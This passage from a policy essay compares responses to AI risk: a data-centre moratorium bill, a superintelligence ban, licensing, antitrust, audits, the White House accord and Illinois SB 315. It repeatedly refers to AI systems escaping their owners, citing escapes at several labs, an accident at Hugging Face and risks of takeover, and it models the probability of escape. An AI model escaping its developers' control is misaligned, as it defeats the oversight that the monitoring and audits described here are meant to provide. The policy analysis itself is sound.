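Giving every citizen an equal share of the AI companies might counter the intelligence curse, but the shares would be hard to keep. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners began the Industrial Revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost power to industrialists. Shareholders who neither worked nor served in the army would depend on courts and police to protect their property. Drago and Laine add that if a country paid its citizens a generous income, it might fall behind one that spent the money on data centres.

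Spreading control of AI more widely is a better defence against coups, because rival groups can watch one another, but it could make a takeover by AI more likely. If ten organisations each had an independent 2% chance of letting a system escape, the chance of at least one escape would be about 18%.

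## What each account asks governments to do

Doom writers and their critics want different laws because they fear different things. If every government banned research on superintelligence, Amazon could still use its current software to score its warehouse workers. A union contract could limit that scoring but would not restrain an AI system that had escaped from its owner.

| Remedy | Danger it answers best | What it leaves open |
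|---|---|---|
| International halt | Sudden takeover | Harm from AI already in use |
| Slower pace | Systems that developers can't yet control | What to do if the extra time brings no solution |
| Outside audits | Hidden faults and secret loyalties | Who must act on a bad report |
| Antitrust action | Private concentration of power | A race among more developers |
| Public ownership of computing power | Dependence on a few companies | Abuse by the government that owns it |
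| Workers' say over deployment | Surveillance and lost bargaining power | Accidents inside AI laboratories |
| Limits on data centres | Local costs and rapid growth in computing power | Research in existing or foreign data centres |

Yudkowsky and Soares propose the most drastic of these, a treaty under which inspectors would monitor all large collections of advanced chips. They suggest requiring monitoring for anyone with more than about eight of the best 2024 chips. They would also outlaw research into more efficient AI, because it could make a limit on chips useless, and they want governments to be ready to destroy an illegal data centre by force. If they are right about superintelligence, a single exception would be fatal. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% might reasonably ask whether bombing a nuclear power's data centre is the greater risk.

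"Pacing the Frontier," the employees' statement, asks only for slower AI development. The extra time would help courts, schools and unions as well as safety researchers, so people who don't expect an AI takeover can also support it.

In Germany, for example, workers have some say over deployment. An employer needs the consent of the elected works council before introducing software that can monitor employees' performance. Since 2021, the council has also been able to call in an AI expert at the employer's expense. These rights give workers some leverage even when they would be easy to replace, but a company with no employees would have no works council to exercise them.

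Public computing power addresses a different problem, which is that only a few companies can afford leading research. California's SB 53 ordered plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. A public laboratory could study questions that don't interest investors, but public ownership alone would not make its models easier to control. Public ownership would also concentrate power in the state, and Davidson and colleagues set their fictional coup in a government project.

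### The moratorium on data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. It covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and other sites above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or very dense server racks.

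The freeze would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. Under those laws, the federal government would have to approve AI products before release, checking among other things that they did not threaten "the future of humanity". Workers would have to share in the gains. Local communities could veto new data centres. The centres could not receive subsidies, raise household electricity bills or harm the environment, and they would have to create union jobs.

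The list draws on both sides of the dispute. Its sponsors cite both Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes people out and Amazon's reported plans to replace 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. But the list has weaknesses as a way to prevent an AI takeover. Companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have, so the freeze would protect today's leaders from new competitors. And approval before release would come too late to prevent an accident during testing, like the one at Hugging Face.

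Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, objected that a moratorium would give China the lead in AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). The bill partly addresses this by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. American companies could not move their chips to those countries, but China could keep building with its own.

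In March most legislators in both parties rejected a national moratorium on data centres. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, after a campaign in which data centres were a major issue. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that on 17 November a group of current and incoming House members called for the bill to be passed. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, also wants a moratorium and urged his party to act before it lost its majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

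The bill still has little chance of becoming law soon. It lapses when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats 56 of the 100 seats in the next Senate. If Hawley joined every Democrat except Fetterman, the bill would have 56 votes, four short of the 60 it would normally need to overcome a filibuster. Trump could also veto the bill if it passed, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

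A second bill is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares want. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced in September, would permanently prohibit superintelligence. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, describes its other provisions. The bill would pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new government department had staff and safety rules. GPT-4 had probably passed that level in 2022. People who recklessly broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. By early November neither house had held a hearing on the bill.

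### Restricting AI or spreading it

A government can try to make AI safer by limiting who may build it, or try to limit the builders' power by helping more people build it. But the first policy can give the remaining builders more power, and the second can make AI less safe.

Suppose the ten organisations in the earlier example are AI companies, and each has a 2% chance per year of letting a system escape. The government then requires a licence with safety conditions that halve each company's risk but are so expensive that only three companies can meet them.

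| Chance of at least one escape in a year | Without the safety conditions | With the safety conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten companies | 18% | 10% |
| Three companies | 6% | 3% |

The safety conditions alone cut the risk from 18% to 10%. The fall from 10% to 3% comes from driving seven companies out, which leaves everyone else dependent on the remaining three. If hospitals, armies and tax offices all used their models, a government would find it very hard to resist a threat by one of those companies to withdraw its service.

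The calculation also assumes that the companies' risks are independent, which may make exclusion look better than it is. If all the companies trained their systems in the same way, one flaw could affect them all, and three companies would be hardly safer than ten. The escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta suggest that some of the risk is shared. The more it is shared, the more the government should prioritise the safety conditions over the number of licences. It could also help smaller companies pay to meet those conditions.

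Suppose a court then splits each of the three remaining companies into three. With nine companies, the risk rises to about 9%, or to 17% if stronger competition leads them to neglect the safety conditions. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would spread capability further, since anyone with suitable computers could run the model and no regulator could recall the copies. Kapoor and Narayanan still oppose restricting AI to a few developers, because a single failure could then hurt everyone who relied on them. They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks and accidents, whoever has the technology.

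Antitrust law has been used to spread technology. In 1956 AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, settled a government case by agreeing to license thousands of patents free of charge, and economists have found that this increased innovation by other companies. Writers who warn of AI doom would not want a court to make companies share the methods for training a superintelligence in the same way.

But a court can weaken a large company without creating more AI laboratories. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and builds them into its own products. Separating its cloud business from its laboratory would reduce its power over customers and competitors and leave the number of laboratories unchanged. A government could also regulate the licence holders as it does many electricity networks, by controlling their prices and requiring them to serve customers on equal terms.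 They could still become politically powerful, but they would have fewer ways to exploit their protected position.

Competition law has already complicated the companies' plans to slow down. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow their work after Amodei's essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Companies in a race, however, are afraid to slow down alone. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for conversations about safety.

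An antitrust waiver would let competing AI companies discuss the pace of development among themselves, and critics of the industry have good reason to distrust such talks. If Congress limited the pace instead, the companies could comply without making an agreement with each other, and voters could remove the legislators who set the limit.

### Agreeing on a measure but not the reason

People who disagree about why AI is dangerous can still support the same law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept a particular decision without agreeing on the principle behind it. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy, arguing that people concerned about present harms and people concerned about long-term risks could cooperate in this way.

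Requiring data centres to report on their operations could draw broad support. Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán have proposed that every AI data centre above 50 megawatts report its environmental effects each year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Environmental groups want to know how much water and electricity the sites use. People who want an international halt need to know where the large sites are and how much power they draw, because inspectors could not enforce a treaty otherwise. Protection for whistleblowers has similarly broad appeal, since an employee might reveal a plot by the owner, an unsafe test or an illegal scheme to monitor staff.

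Members of such a coalition can disagree about how much the government should make public. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the rules under which the government reviews advanced models before release. The review process is voluntary and confidential. Someone who fears an AI takeover might accept some secrecy, because publishing a flaw could help an attacker, but someone who fears an alliance between the state and the AI companies needs to see what they have agreed.

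Agreement is also easy when a law requires very little. In September the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. It would direct state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need, but regulators could decide not to. Senate Democrats blocked the bill, which critics called largely symbolic, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026).

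The moratorium's supporters are harder to keep together because they want different things. A company that offered to build its own solar plant, hire union workers and pay its neighbours might satisfy environmental campaigners, unions and the town, but people who feared superintelligence would have gained only a delay. The bill guards against this by keeping the freeze in place until all its conditions are met, which also makes the freeze much harder to end.

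### The White House accord and Illinois's SB 315

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for making sure problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The one-page text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports.

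It covers training as well as release, so it is better suited than the moratorium bill's approval rule to accidents like the one at Hugging Face. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method. A company can therefore choose who judges it, much as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

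At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of the month. They will "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make it easier to check whether a company has met its commitments, but not whether its auditor has done a good job.

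Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. A company that broke it might still get into legal trouble, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue businesses that deceive their customers and has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies for possible deception. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, may or may not treat the accord as a promise to the public. The accord therefore leaves most of the power with the companies and some with presidential appointees.

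Illinois has made safety audits compulsory under SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) distinguishes this from the disclosure rules in other states. A legal duty to be audited gives power to the state and to auditors, and a company can't skip the audit when a competitor pulls ahead. Illinois can also enforce its law without the president's approval.

Even so, a binding law can be weak. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but Anthropic took in that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. An audit requirement also does little good if the auditor lacks access or nobody has to act on the findings. California has begun to address auditor quality by creating a process to validate auditors.

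Congress could override the states. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to replace only weaker state laws. Her version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement. Illinois could then keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones, and companies and their American competitors would face the same national minimum. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and the bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
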